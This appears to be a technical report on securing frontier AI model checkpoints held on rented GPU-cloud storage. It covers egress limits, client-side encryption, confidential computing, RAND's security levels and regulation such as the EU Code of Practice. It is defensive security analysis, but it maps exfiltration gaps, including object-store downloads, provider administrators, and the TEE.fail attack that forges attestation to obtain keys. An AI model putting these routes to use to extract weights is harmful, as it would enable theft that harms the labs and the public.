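Anthropic says its limits restrict data leaving the "secure computing environments where AI model weights reside", but doesn't say whether these environments include storage run by its cloud providers. In general, whether such a limit covers data leaving that storage depends on the route the data takes. The answers in the table are inferences, and they assume that the lab applies its limit where its GPU cluster connects to the internet.

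| Route | Does the limit apply? |
|---|---|
| From a GPU server to the internet | Yes |
| From the shared file system to a GPU server, then to the internet | Yes, when the data leaves the cluster |
| From the object store to a machine outside the cluster | No, because the data leaves through the provider's network |
| From the storage servers to the provider's own machines | No |
| From one of the provider's sites to another | Not if the storage system copies the data itself |
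| On a drive that someone carries out | No |

The object store is the largest gap, because downloads from outside are one of its normal uses. To close it, the provider would have to limit outbound data at the storage itself, or the lab would have to block requests from networks it hasn't approved. Anthropic has two controls that could help. One prevents anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter. The other rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, even with valid credentials. If the second control covers every bucket that holds checkpoints, an outsider couldn't use a stolen key from their own machine.

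At least the storage restriction relies on cloud features, so the provider's software has to enforce it. Neither control is likely to stop an administrator at the provider who can bypass that software.

Anthropic requires outside partners to have security controls equivalent to its own, and Jason Clinton, its deputy chief information security officer, replied to Habryka that ASL-3 protections extend to all of Anthropic's cloud environments. Anthropic's examples of these controls include audit logging, logical separation and protection against insiders, but not egress limits. The list isn't complete and is about running models for customers, so it doesn't show which controls apply to checkpoint storage.

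*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by the RAND study's first author, Nevo, recommends hardening every interface to model weights, including those that insiders use, and suggests limiting throughput as one way to do so. A single low limit would make checkpoint storage useless for training, since loading 14 TB in 15 seconds takes about 7.5 terabits per second. The storage would need a high limit for the lab's own GPU servers and a very low one for everything else. CoreWeave's launch announcement for its object store doesn't mention any way for customers to cap outbound traffic.

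## What can a lab do to protect checkpoints on storage it does not run?

A lab can encrypt checkpoints on its own servers before saving them, so the provider's storage never holds readable weights. Encryption is fast enough for frontier training, and most of the work is managing keys and adapting software. It doesn't protect the weights on the GPU servers, which have to decrypt them to use them. Confidential computing, in which the hardware hides a program's memory from whoever runs the server, partly protects those weights but is weak against someone who can physically tamper with the machine. A lab can also store fewer checkpoints or run the storage itself.

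The table shows how each measure changes who can read the weights. The entries are inferences from how the measures work.

| Measure | Readers it removes | Readers who remain |
|---|---|---|
| Client-side encryption | Storage administrators, the storage vendor, other tenants, thieves with a storage login | Lab staff and jobs that can get the keys, and anyone who controls a GPU server that is using the weights |
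| Confidential computing, added to client-side encryption | Provider staff who control the GPU server's software | Lab staff and jobs, and attackers with physical access |
| Recovery from other servers' memory | None, but the lab can store fewer copies | Everyone who can read the remaining copies |
| Weights stored apart from optimizer state | The provider's storage staff, if the weights go elsewhere | Whoever runs the other storage |
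| Short retention | People who gain access after the deletion | Everyone who has access before it |
| Lab-run storage on rented servers | The provider's and vendor's storage administrators | People who control the rented hardware |

### Client-side encryption step by step

No frontier lab appears to have published how it encrypts its checkpoints, or whether it does so before saving them. A workable procedure would look like this:

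1. The lab runs a key service on machines that the GPU cloud doesn't control, for example in its own building. The service holds a master key that never leaves it.
2. To save a checkpoint, each GPU server copies its slice from GPU memory into main memory, as it would for an ordinary save.
3. The server generates a random data key for each file and encrypts the file with AES-GCM, a way of using AES that also adds a tag for detecting later changes.
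4. The key service wraps the data key with the master key. The server writes the encrypted file and the wrapped key to the provider's storage, then erases the plain data key.
5. After a failure, each server reads the files it needs and sends the wrapped keys to the key service. The service checks the server's identity and returns the data keys, and the server decrypts the files and loads them onto its GPUs.

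AES-GCM needs a number, called a nonce, that never repeats under the same key, because a repeat can reveal information about both pieces of data. Using a fresh key for each file prevents such repeats between files. Suppose the software instead kept one key for the whole run and used the training step as the nonce. If the job saved step 5,000, crashed, went back to step 4,900 and reached step 5,000 again, it would encrypt slightly different weights with the same key and nonce.

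With this procedure, a storage administrator who copies the checkpoint directory, or someone who opens an old snapshot or steals a bucket's access key, gets only encrypted files. The key service also gives the lab its own record of every checkpoint load, which the provider's storage may not supply. The service can deny keys to unfamiliar machines or require a second person's approval before releasing the keys to old checkpoints. ByteDance's engineers rarely read old checkpoints, so the extra approval might cause little delay.

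The procedure doesn't stop a thief who can start a job under an approved account, because the key service will give that job the keys. It also doesn't stop people with root access to a GPU server, who may include the provider's staff in a managed service.

### Speed is not the obstacle

To write a 14 TB checkpoint in 60 seconds, a cluster has to encrypt 233 GB per second, or about 0.23 GB per second on each of 1,000 servers. One core of a recent Intel server processor can encrypt up to about 13.9 GB per second with AES-GCM, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). At that rate, each server would need less than 2% of one core, and server processors have dozens.

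Each server has more data to encrypt if only one replica of the model writes the checkpoint, as in Meta's system. If that replica occupies 1,024 GPUs in 128 servers, each server has to encrypt 109 GB.

| Time allowed for the save | Rate per server, 1,000 servers | Share of one core | Rate per server, 128 servers | Share of one core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 0.23 GB/s | 1.7% | 1.8 GB/s | 13% |
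| 15 seconds | 0.93 GB/s | 6.7% | 7.3 GB/s | 52% |

Encryption needs only about half a core per server even in the most demanding case, with 128 servers and a 15-second save. Decryption runs at a similar speed, so after a failure one core could decrypt a server's 109 GB in about eight seconds, and eight cores could do it in about one second.

These are ideal rates, and slow software could fall far short of them. To approach them, the program has to use the processor's built-in AES instructions and divide the work among several cores. There doesn't appear to be a published test of client-side encryption on a frontier-sized checkpoint. But the margin is so large that speed alone is a poor reason for a lab to leave its checkpoints readable.

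### Lost keys and awkward files

Losing the master key would make every checkpoint useless, which for a lab could be as bad as a successful ransomware attack. The lab therefore needs several copies in different places, with rules that stop one person from using or destroying them all. The wrapped keys are easy to back up because they are tiny. A run with 2,160 checkpoints of 1,000 files each would produce about 70 MB of 32-byte keys, or somewhat more once wrapped. The key service also has to stay online, because a cluster that can't get its keys after a failure can't restart from a stored checkpoint.

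Some systems can transfer data directly between storage and GPU memory, bypassing the server's main memory. With client-side encryption, the GPU would have to decrypt that data itself. Most labs would probably send the data through main memory instead. This adds little overhead when saving, because the training software usually makes a copy there anyway, but it may slow loading.

A lab has to compress checkpoints before encrypting them, because encrypted data doesn't compress. Schemes that store only the changes between two versions of a model, like Cursor's, also have to compute those changes before encryption, which the training software can do.

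Resharding, which means loading a checkpoint onto a different arrangement of GPUs, causes more trouble. ByteDance's software reads only the parts of each file that a GPU needs. If a server has encrypted a 14 GB file as a single unit, a GPU that needs 1 GB of it has to wait for the server to read and decrypt all 14 GB, because AES-GCM can't confirm the data is intact until it reaches the end. The lab can avoid this by encrypting the file in small pieces, each with its own 16-byte authentication tag. With 64 MB pieces, the tags take up negligible storage.

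Existing tools also need to read a file's header, which lists the name, shape and position of each tensor (a block of numbers, such as one layer's weights). *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends Safetensors, a popular format for model weights, by encrypting each tensor under its own key and encrypting those keys with a master key. The header stays readable, so software can still find and load individual tensors, and it carries a digital signature to detect tampering.

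The drawback is that a storage administrator can read the header too. Tensor names and shapes reveal much of a model's design, which frontier labs usually keep secret. A lab could encrypt the header as well, but would then have to adapt every tool that uses it. The lab's own engineers could also load encrypted data by mistake, because an ordinary Safetensors program can open a CryptoTensors file without an error and treat the encrypted numbers as weights.

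CryptoTensors lets the user choose which tensors to encrypt. Encrypting the whole checkpoint is safer than encrypting only the 16-bit weights, because training software often stores a 32-bit copy of the weights with the optimizer state. A thief could round that copy to get the 16-bit weights. The optimizer state is much larger than the weights, but encryption takes little compute.

Zhu and colleagues built a proof of concept for distributing finished models, not for training runs in which thousands of processes write at once, and they leave the protection of the key service out of scope. They mention that CoreWeave's model-loading software, Tensorizer, can encrypt a model in chunks, but they criticise its limited key management and custom format. The components for client-side encryption are therefore available, but a lab would have to fit them into its own training software.

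### Confidential computing and attestation

Client-side encryption protects checkpoints in storage, but the weights and keys are still readable on the GPU server while the job runs. A key service that checks only a login or certificate can't detect whether someone has altered that server to copy its memory. With confidential computing, the processor keeps the job's memory encrypted with a key that the provider's operating system never has, and the hardware produces signed evidence of which software it loaded at startup. Checking that evidence is called attestation.

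NVIDIA builds a private signing key into each GPU on its systems. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes how an attestation service compares the GPU's attestation report, and a similar one from an Intel or AMD processor, with known-good values. If they match, the model's owner can send the decryption keys into the protected memory. In NVIDIA's published reference design for containers, a key service sends the keys automatically, so the model stays encrypted until the hardware has passed the check.

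A lab could use the same check for checkpoints. Suppose an engineer at the provider changed the software on a GPU server to copy the weights to another machine. When the server restarted and requested the checkpoint's keys, its evidence would no longer match, and the lab's key service would not release them. If the engineer instead left the software unchanged and tried to read the job's memory from the provider's operating system, they would see only encrypted data.

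Confidential computing protects data in use, not files on a disk, so a lab still needs client-side encryption. The training job has to encrypt each checkpoint before saving it, because saving moves the data out of protected memory. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft aimed at stopping the most capable states, goes further and calls for data to arrive encrypted, become readable only inside the AI chip, and leave it encrypted again.

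Attestation also can't show that the approved software is safe. The evidence covers the software only as it was at startup, so it doesn't show whether an intruder has since exploited a flaw. And a lab employee who can get a malicious program approved will receive the keys.

### Confidential computing across many GPUs

A frontier training job uses thousands of GPUs, so protecting one of them isn't enough. NVIDIA's protection covered up to eight GPUs together on its HGX servers and covers 72 on the newer Vera Rubin racks.

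| System | Extent of the protection | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| HGX H100 (Hopper) | 8 GPUs | Generally available, according to NVIDIA |
| HGX B200 and B300 (Blackwell) | Up to 8 GPUs, with encrypted links between them | Supported, according to NVIDIA |
| Grace Blackwell NVL72 | Number of GPUs protected together not stated | NVIDIA announced support in October 2026 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | A rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs as one unit | In CoreWeave's cloud since October 2026 |

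NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the Vera Rubin rack as a single security domain, and VentureBeat calls it the first system to offer this protection across a whole rack. Patrizio (2026) reports in *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* that CoreWeave now offers Vera Rubin.

On 21 October 2026, NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal, a version of its confidential computing service for frontier labs that rent dedicated servers. According to 界面新闻's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), the developer manages its own software while the hardware protects the model in memory. CoreWeave, Azure, Nebius and Nscale support NVIDIA's confidential computing in some form, but the article doesn't specify which offer the bare-metal version. Cohere, an AI company, plans to use it in its model-hosting service. NVIDIA's examples mostly involve running finished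 models, and none shows a frontier lab using it for a large training run.

The connections between servers may be the main difficulty for such a run. GPUs in different servers normally exchange data through network cards that read GPU memory directly. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential computing blocks this on the Blackwell system they tested, so the data has to go through both servers' main processors, over a connection that reached about 10 GB per second for each GPU. Large clusters often give each GPU a network link of about 50 GB per second, most of which could go unused. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure traffic between servers, and it is unclear from NVIDIA's descriptions of its newer racks whether the restriction still applies. A new hardware standard, TDISP, could eventually let network cards exchange data with protected GPUs directly.

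The slower connection matters less for checkpoints. With 14 TB spread over 1,024 GPUs, each GPU has to move about 14 GB into main memory, which takes about a second and a half at 10 GB per second. In another of Asad and Grunseid's tests, the connection reached only 3.5 GB per second, and at that speed the move would take about four seconds.

### The cost in training speed

Asad and Grunseid also trained two models on a single server with eight Blackwell GPUs, with and without confidential computing. Confidential computing increased the time per training step from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds, or 13%, for a model with 41 billion weights, and slowed training by 11% for a model with about 43 billion. If a large cluster slowed down by the same amount, a 90-day run would take 10 to 12 days longer.

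The slowdown came entirely from encrypting the traffic between GPUs, and the calculations ran about as fast as before. Faster arithmetic therefore makes the relative slowdown larger. When the 41-billion-weight model used an 8-bit format, each step took 24% longer with protection on. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) found the same cause in tests with two and four GPUs. GPT2-XL, which exchanged data 142 times per step, had nearly four times the encryption overhead of BERT-Large, which exchanged data 38 times.

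The slowdown is smaller when running a finished model. Asad and Grunseid put it at 1–3% with well-chosen settings, but at 30–40% with common software that nobody had adapted. NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal speed and has measured slowdowns of 1–7.5%. These figures matter for evaluation and for the part of reinforcement learning in which the model generates attempts, since both load copies of the weights.

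Confidential computing also disables detailed GPU profiling, because the measurements could leak information about the protected data. A lab that relies on this profiling to speed up its training might consider losing it a bigger drawback than the 13%.

Both sets of results come from companies with an interest in the technology. NVIDIA sells the hardware, and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai. Both groups assumed the protection works and measured only its overhead.

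### Attackers who can touch the server

Thiergart and colleagues warn that commercial confidential computing isn't meant to withstand physical attacks. This limitation is serious for rented servers, because the provider's technicians have to open them for repairs. On Blackwell, the GPU's protection also depends on the Intel or AMD processor beside it, so an attacker who defeats that processor may not need to attack the GPU.

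Academic researchers demonstrated such an attack, TEE.fail, in October 2025. They placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. From this they recovered keys that Intel processors use to sign attestation evidence, and showed that the attack also undermines NVIDIA's confidential computing. An attacker with these keys could make an unprotected server look like a protected one. If the lab's key service accepted the forged evidence, it would send the checkpoint keys to the attacker.

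The attack requires physical access to the machine and control of its software. An outside hacker is unlikely to have both, but a provider's employee might. The lab could make the attack harder by requiring locked, monitored racks and the presence of two people whenever someone opens a server. It could also have its key service refuse requests from machines recently offline for repairs until someone has inspected them.

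Thiergart and colleagues describe another gap, in which an attacker extracts data by combining several operations that the system permits individually. Outsiders have difficulty looking for further flaws. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's system, describes it as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

NVIDIA's protections also don't cover other companies' chips. elsiejang1 argues in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that a lab's weights are only as secure as the least secure chip and data centre it uses. Anthropic reportedly uses Amazon's Trainium chips for its main training runs, so it would have to rely on Amazon's separate security design for those. If it copied the weights to rented NVIDIA servers for evaluation, a thief could target whichever system was easier to attack.

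### Recovery from other servers' memory

A lab can store fewer checkpoints if it relies on them less often to recover from failures. In Meta's system for 100,000 GPUs, a failed replica of the model copies its state from a healthy one. Amazon sells a similar feature, which it announced in December 2025 in *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod now supports checkpointless training*.

AWS's *In-process recovery and checkpointless training* describes the stages of the recovery. If a server fails in the middle of a training step, the other servers go back to the start of that step and send a copy of the model's state to the replacement. If the server fails while the optimizer is updating the weights, the healthy replicas finish the update first. Either way, the job loses at most one step of work. This requires at least two full copies of the optimizer state in GPU memory, and each extra copy is about the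 size of one checkpoint. For the trillion-weight model, that is 14 TB, or the memory of about 77 Blackwell GPUs, less than 1% of a 10,000-GPU cluster.

Viswanathan reports in *Checkpointless training on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod* that recovery took under two minutes, compared with 15 to 30 minutes or more by the usual method, and that clusters with thousands of chips spent up to 95% of their time on useful training.

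Checkpointless training still needs stored checkpoints. If so many servers fail at once that no complete copy is left in memory, AWS's software loads a checkpoint from storage. The lab also needs stored checkpoints to undo a bad stretch of training and to evaluate the model.

The number of saves may also fall by less than you would expect. Suppose, hypothetically, that 95% of failures no longer need a stored checkpoint. At Llama 3's failure rate, the time between failures that do need one rises from about 3 hours to 62. But the best interval between saves grows with the square root of that time, so for a save that takes 15 seconds, it rises only from about 10 minutes to 43. A lab willing to lose half a day's work in a rare disaster could save once a day instead.

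Writing one checkpoint a day to storage instead of 24 does not remove anyone's access to the weights. The storage administrator can still read that checkpoint, and one is enough to obtain the weights. The extra copies in GPU memory add little risk, since they are on servers that already hold the weights and they disappear when the job ends.

### Splitting and deleting checkpoints

Training software often writes weights and optimizer state to separate files, so a lab could store them in different places. About 6 TB of the trillion-weight model's 14 TB is weights, in 16-bit and 32-bit form. The lab could keep these on a small system of its own and leave the other 8 TB, Adam's two averages, with the provider. The averages don't contain the weights, but they reveal something about how the weights were changing. A restart would then require matching versions from both storage systems.

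The lab can discard everything but the 2 TB of 16-bit weights from checkpoints it keeps only for evaluation. This cuts the storage bill by a factor of seven but does not protect against theft, because the weights are what a thief wants. Splitting a checkpoint adds little protection if the lab already encrypts all of it before saving it.

Keeping checkpoints for a short time mainly helps against future intruders. A lab that keeps the last three hourly checkpoints and one from each week would have about 16 at the end of a 90-day run, instead of 2,160. Someone who breaks in during the run can still take the newest checkpoint, but someone who breaks in a year later will find none if the lab has deleted the remaining 16 and any snapshots have expired. If the lab encrypts each checkpoint with a separate key, it can destroy the key without relying on the provider to erase the disks.

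A lab will want to keep some checkpoints for research or to investigate problems that appear later. It could copy these to storage in its own building and delete them from the provider's. At 100 gigabits per second, a 14 TB checkpoint takes 19 minutes to transfer, so moving one a day is practical. The lab would have to make a controlled exception to its limits on outbound data.

### Storage run by the lab on rented servers

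A lab that rents bare-metal servers can also fill some of them with disks and run its own file system. Ninety daily checkpoints of 14 TB come to 1,260 TB. If each server had 60 TB of flash storage, as some of CoreWeave's GPU servers do, the lab would need 21 servers, or 42 to keep two copies. To save a checkpoint in 60 seconds, each server would have to write about 11 GB per second, which several fast drives together should be able to do. Keeping every hourly checkpoint for the same 90 days would take about 500 servers for a single copy.

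A lab that runs its own storage software removes the accounts that the provider's and vendor's engineers may have on a managed system. The lab also decides how long to keep snapshots, logs every read and chooses which machines can connect. But if it licenses the software from a company such as VAST, it may still need that company's engineers to log in when something breaks. The lab should agree with the company in advance on how they connect, and watch what they do.

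The provider still controls the hardware, and most servers have a small separate computer for remote management that can restart the server or start it with a different operating system. If the lab stored the disk keys on the server, someone with access to this computer could start the server with their own operating system and read the checkpoints. The lab should have each storage server fetch its disk keys from the lab's key service when it starts. A technician who removed a disk or restarted the server would then get only encrypted data, but someone who took over the running server could still read the files.

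Client-side encryption also closes that last gap, because the storage server never has the keys. A lab that already uses it gains little secrecy from running the storage itself. The stronger reasons for doing so are control over deletion and protection from a provider's administrator who might destroy the checkpoints. The lab has to weigh these benefits against the cost of staff to run the storage and the risk that its own mistake stops the training run.

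Whichever storage the lab chooses, the current weights are also on the provider's GPU servers during training. Provider staff with root access to those servers can copy the weights without a checkpoint. On bare metal with confidential computing, they would probably need to tamper with the hardware to do so.

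## What do standards, laws and labs' own commitments require?

Few standards or laws mention checkpoints, and none of the main ones sets detailed rules for storing them on a GPU cloud. The most detailed guidance on protecting weights is RAND's voluntary scale of five security levels. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a legal requirement. Labs that sign it agree to keep a register of every place that holds unreleased weights and to encrypt those weights. California requires large developers to publish their approach to security but lets them choose it. These rules apply to the lab, so they mostly bind the GPU cloud through its contract with the lab, and outsiders can check very little. By RAND's scale, CoreWeave's shared file system falls short of even the second level, SL2, unless the lab encrypts its checkpoints first.

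### RAND's five levels

RAND introduced the security levels in its 2024 study of how weights could be stolen. Each level is defined by the attackers a system should be able to stop and comes with a list of the measures this probably requires, including all those from lower levels. The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. RAND offers the lists as a rough guide, not a standard, so a lab that claims to be at SL3 is giving its own assessment.

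| Level | Attackers it should stop | Where the weights may be | Encryption | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | The lab's own devices and cloud accounts | At least 128-bit | Only relevant staff, with a log |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Servers only, with checks for stray copies | At least 256-bit, with keys in a key manager; no readable weights on unencrypted networks | Hardware security keys, and logs that nobody can edit |
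| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | A few centrally managed places, on machines that no other organisation uses | As for SL2 | Only through interfaces that make copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Physically separate systems | Confidential computing as well | Hardware limits on all outbound data |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network | No back-up way to recover keys | Supervision for everyone who enters |

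For rented storage, the biggest change between RAND's security levels comes from SL2 to SL3, because SL2 isn't designed to stop insiders and a GPU cloud's storage administrator can do much the same damage as an insider at the lab. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2.

At SL3, even authorised staff may not read the weights directly, because anyone who can read them can copy them. RAND suggests three alternatives:

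- Staff use only functions that the security team has checked, such as one that takes text and returns the model's answer.
- Staff run any code they like on a secure system with a cap on its total output, for example 1% of the size of the weights per year.
- Staff work freely with the weights on a network with no outside connections, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave.

RAND would let up to 100 people use the capped system, up to 50 use the isolated network, and up to 20 copy the weights. The experts disagreed about these numbers. Some thought that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. They also disagreed about whether output limits work.

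The second option works only if the cap on total output is strict. RAND suggests giving each approved researcher 1 GB of output a month, and uses 50 accounts as an example. If all 50 used their full allowance, they could take 600 GB a year. That is 30% of the trillion-weight model at 16 bits per weight, and slightly more than the whole model in a 4-bit format. A total cap of 1% of the 16-bit model would be 20 GB a year, which the 50 accounts would use up in 12 days at that rate.

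### Applying the levels to checkpoints

RAND limits the number of places that hold weights, not the number of files, so a directory with 2,160 hourly checkpoints could count as one place. RAND also accepts separate copies for training, research and production.

SL3 requires several people, including a senior executive, to approve each new full copy of the weights. Taken literally, this would mean 43 approvals a day at the rate Meta's system saves checkpoints. RAND also lets labs approve a number of copies in advance, so a lab could presumably approve an automatic schedule once and require fresh approval only for a new bucket or site. Copies that nobody at the lab decided to make, such as CoreWeave's automatic snapshots and cached objects, are harder to fit into this approval process.

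Some provider storage can fall short of the lower levels too. SL1 calls for a log of which account accessed the weights and when, and CoreWeave doesn't describe one for Distributed File Storage, its shared file system. SL2 forbids sending readable weights over an unencrypted channel. Distributed File Storage doesn't encrypt its network traffic, so a lab that saves checkpoints there breaks this rule unless it uses client-side encryption.

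Slow patching is another obstacle. RAND calls for security updates on production systems within 21 days at SL2, and critical ones within seven days at SL3. Most of the neoclouds that SemiAnalysis tracked installed fixes once a month or less often. At SL3, any supplier whose staff or software could access the weights has to be as secure as the lab. A lab using a neocloud that patches this slowly would have to get it to update its systems faster or prevent it from accessing the weights.

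SL3 also rules out storing weights on machines shared with other organisations. RAND gives AWS GovCloud, a separate part of Amazon's cloud for sensitive government work, as an example of a suitable network, and excludes standard AWS. Distributed File Storage doesn't meet this requirement because its tenants share machines.

It is less clear whether a lab at SL3 could store checkpoints on shared machines if it encrypted them itself. RAND already requires encryption at SL1 and SL2, so the ban on shared machines seems to cover encrypted weights. But at those levels the cloud provider may hold the keys, and a break-in at the provider could expose both the keys and the data. If only the lab has the keys, another tenant who gets into the storage can't read the checkpoints. A lab could reasonably argue that this achieves the purpose of the rule, though it would not meet the wording.

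SL4 has more effect on where checkpoints can be stored. It requires hardware to limit how much data leaves the protected area, for example to 5% of the size of the weights per year. For the trillion-weight model, that is 100 GB a year, or about 25 kilobits per second. Sending out a single 14 TB checkpoint would use up 140 years of that allowance. The checkpoint storage therefore has to be inside the protected area with the GPUs, and the lab can't routinely send backups to another site over the network.

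The protected area can be a whole data centre, but the lab's hardware needs at least a room of its own. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't meet these requirements, although a more specialised service might.

### SL5 from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet possible and expected that labs would need help from the national security community to reach it. Since then, a non-profit, the SL5 Task Force, has worked with engineers from the labs, government specialists and data-centre companies on a plan. The group wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a US lab should then be able to activate SL5 within three to six months of deciding to.

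Thiergart and colleagues wrote the task force's draft standard, which covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. The draft has no separate rules for checkpoints, but its rules for weights would change how a lab stores checkpoints.

The weights would stay in "Weight Enclaves", isolated areas inside a larger network that has no outside connections. Each enclave would have to fit in one building or site, and hardware would limit how much data could leave it. Anything above that limit, such as a checkpoint being copied to a second site, would have to travel on encrypted physical media.

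This would rule out some current practices. Cursor sent clusters in other regions a few gigabytes of changes after every step of reinforcement learning. A limit as low as 100 GB a year would stop that within a few dozen steps. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training across several sites may be infeasible under their rules, and mention a speculative alternative in which the sites exchange updates once a day by physical delivery.

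The draft would also restrict who can go near the storage. Two people with the highest level of clearance would have to be present at all times, and everyone else, including vendors' staff, would need an escort. The network would have no outside connection, so a VAST engineer couldn't log in remotely to repair the file system. The keys for encrypted data would be stored in a protected part of each AI chip that the server's own software can't reach.

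Under the draft, the lab's own chief security officer or site security manager can accredit a facility. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. They also doubt that private background checks are enough against a hostile state. Security leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the work, but according to the draft, contributors don't necessarily endorse everything in it.

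RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) gives a more optimistic assessment of security for running trained models. It describes an SL5 facility that stakeholders could build now with proven technology. The facility would use data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components work as intended. But it needs fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

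A training cluster would be much harder to run this way. Engineers change training software often, and the cluster produces a new version of the weights at every step. The lab also has to move at least some checkpoints to wherever it will test or use the model, whereas a facility that runs a finished model can take the weights in once and never let them out.

### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 show

GPU clouds commonly offer customers a SOC 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate as evidence of their security. Both are useful, but neither shows that a storage administrator can't read a checkpoint.

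In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant examines the controls a provider has described. A Type 1 report covers the design of those controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. Every report must cover security, but confidentiality, the category most relevant to stored weights, is optional.

ISO/IEC 27001 is a standard for managing information security. To get a certificate, a company has to assess its risks, choose controls to deal with them and keep reviewing the results. The company decides which parts of its business the certificate covers, and it can leave out controls on the standard's list if it explains why.

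A provider that gives storage access only to administrators who need it, and reviews the list every three months, could pass an audit even if every administrator on the list can read every checkpoint. The auditor checks that the provider follows its process, while the customer has to judge whether that process is strict enough for a frontier model.

A lab should also check what the documents leave out. A SOC 2 report can exclude a supplier's controls, which auditors call the carve-out method. If CoreWeave's report carved out VAST, it would show little about who at VAST can log in to the storage. The report also lists tasks that the provider expects the customer to do, which might include turning on audit logs.

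The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares widely used standards, including SOC 2, ISO 27001 and several from NIST, with the needs of frontier training. It finds that most of their controls remain useful but that the standards were not designed for frontier training. In particular, they don't define weights, checkpoints or training runs as critical data, and they don't adequately cover access to checkpoint systems or protection against tampering. They also lack common terms for events such as weight theft or checkpoint manipulation.

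Security standards usually require stronger protection for more important data. If a provider classes a checkpoint as an ordinary customer file, it can follow the standard and still give the checkpoint only ordinary protection. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system and building on the high-impact baseline in SP 800-53B, NIST's strictest general set of controls.

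The study covers only data centres with one owner and one tenant. Rented storage involves at least a lab and a GPU cloud, and often a storage vendor, so the gaps there are probably larger.

### New guidance from NIST and ETSI

In July 2026 NIST published a draft of SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), and accepted comments until 25 September. Guo and Tomlinson write that AI data centres still lack established security standards, guidelines and best practices. Their draft is meant to help NIST develop guidelines later, and private companies can use it voluntarily.

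Guo and Tomlinson describe storage with several tiers and note that training needs frequent checkpoints. They discuss checkpoints mainly as a way to recover from failures and set no specific rule for storing them. They do call for security requirements for AI models, including weights, and for intermediate data, which could include checkpoints.

Some of the paper's other points apply directly to rented storage. It describes a "Trust Dilemma" in which users, model owners and data-centre operators share machines without fully trusting each other, and it warns about the remote-management computers built into servers, including storage servers. It also mentions limits on outbound data, but only for some high-security data centres.

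In early 2026 the European standards body ETSI published a broader standard, EN 304 223, with baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. It requires developers and operators to keep an inventory of their assets, control access to models and dispose of models securely. A lab that followed it would have to know where its checkpoints are, but the standard doesn't limit the number of copies or specify who should hold the keys. Because it covers AI systems of all kinds, its requirements are much less demanding than those of SL3.

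### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can show that it complies. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show compliance in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed.

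An earlier draft of the Code named RAND's SL3 as the minimum. Under the final version, each company instead sets a security goal, which must cover insiders, non-state outside attackers and any other attackers it expects. The first two groups are roughly the attackers in SL3.

The Code contains both of the measures that matter most for stored checkpoints, a register of copies and encryption. An appendix lists these measures for unreleased weights:

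- The lab keeps a secure internal register of all devices and locations that store the weights.
- It controls access to those devices and gets an alert if someone copies weights to a device it doesn't manage.
- It encrypts the weights in storage and in transit with at least 256-bit security, and keeps the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip designed to protect them.
- It decrypts the weights only for legitimate use, and only into memory that doesn't retain data without power.
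- It uses confidential computing where appropriate.

A lab can use other measures if they achieve the same aims. It must protect the weights until it publishes them for download or securely deletes them, so a checkpoint forgotten in a storage bucket would still be covered years later. The Code makes an exception for models less capable than one that anyone can download.

The register should include copies at a GPU cloud, because it covers all locations, whoever owns them. A thorough one would also list snapshots, archives and caches. A lab that used Distributed File Storage without encrypting its checkpoints first would have trouble meeting the encryption measure. VAST's software decrypts each checkpoint after saving it, to make it smaller. It is less clear whether this meets the decryption measure, because a lab and a regulator could disagree about whether it counts as legitimate use.

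The duty falls on the lab, not its GPU cloud provider. The NIS2 Directive, a separate EU law on network security, sets general security duties for cloud providers but has no specific rules for weights. To keep its promises under the Code, the lab needs a contract that requires the provider to tell it where copies of the weights are.

The European Commission can ask a lab for documents, evaluate its model and, since August 2026, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Code also calls for independent security reviews. But the register is internal, so the public can't see whether a lab has one or whether it is complete. An inspector with the lab's register would still need the GPU cloud's records to find a copy the lab had missed.

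### California and the US government

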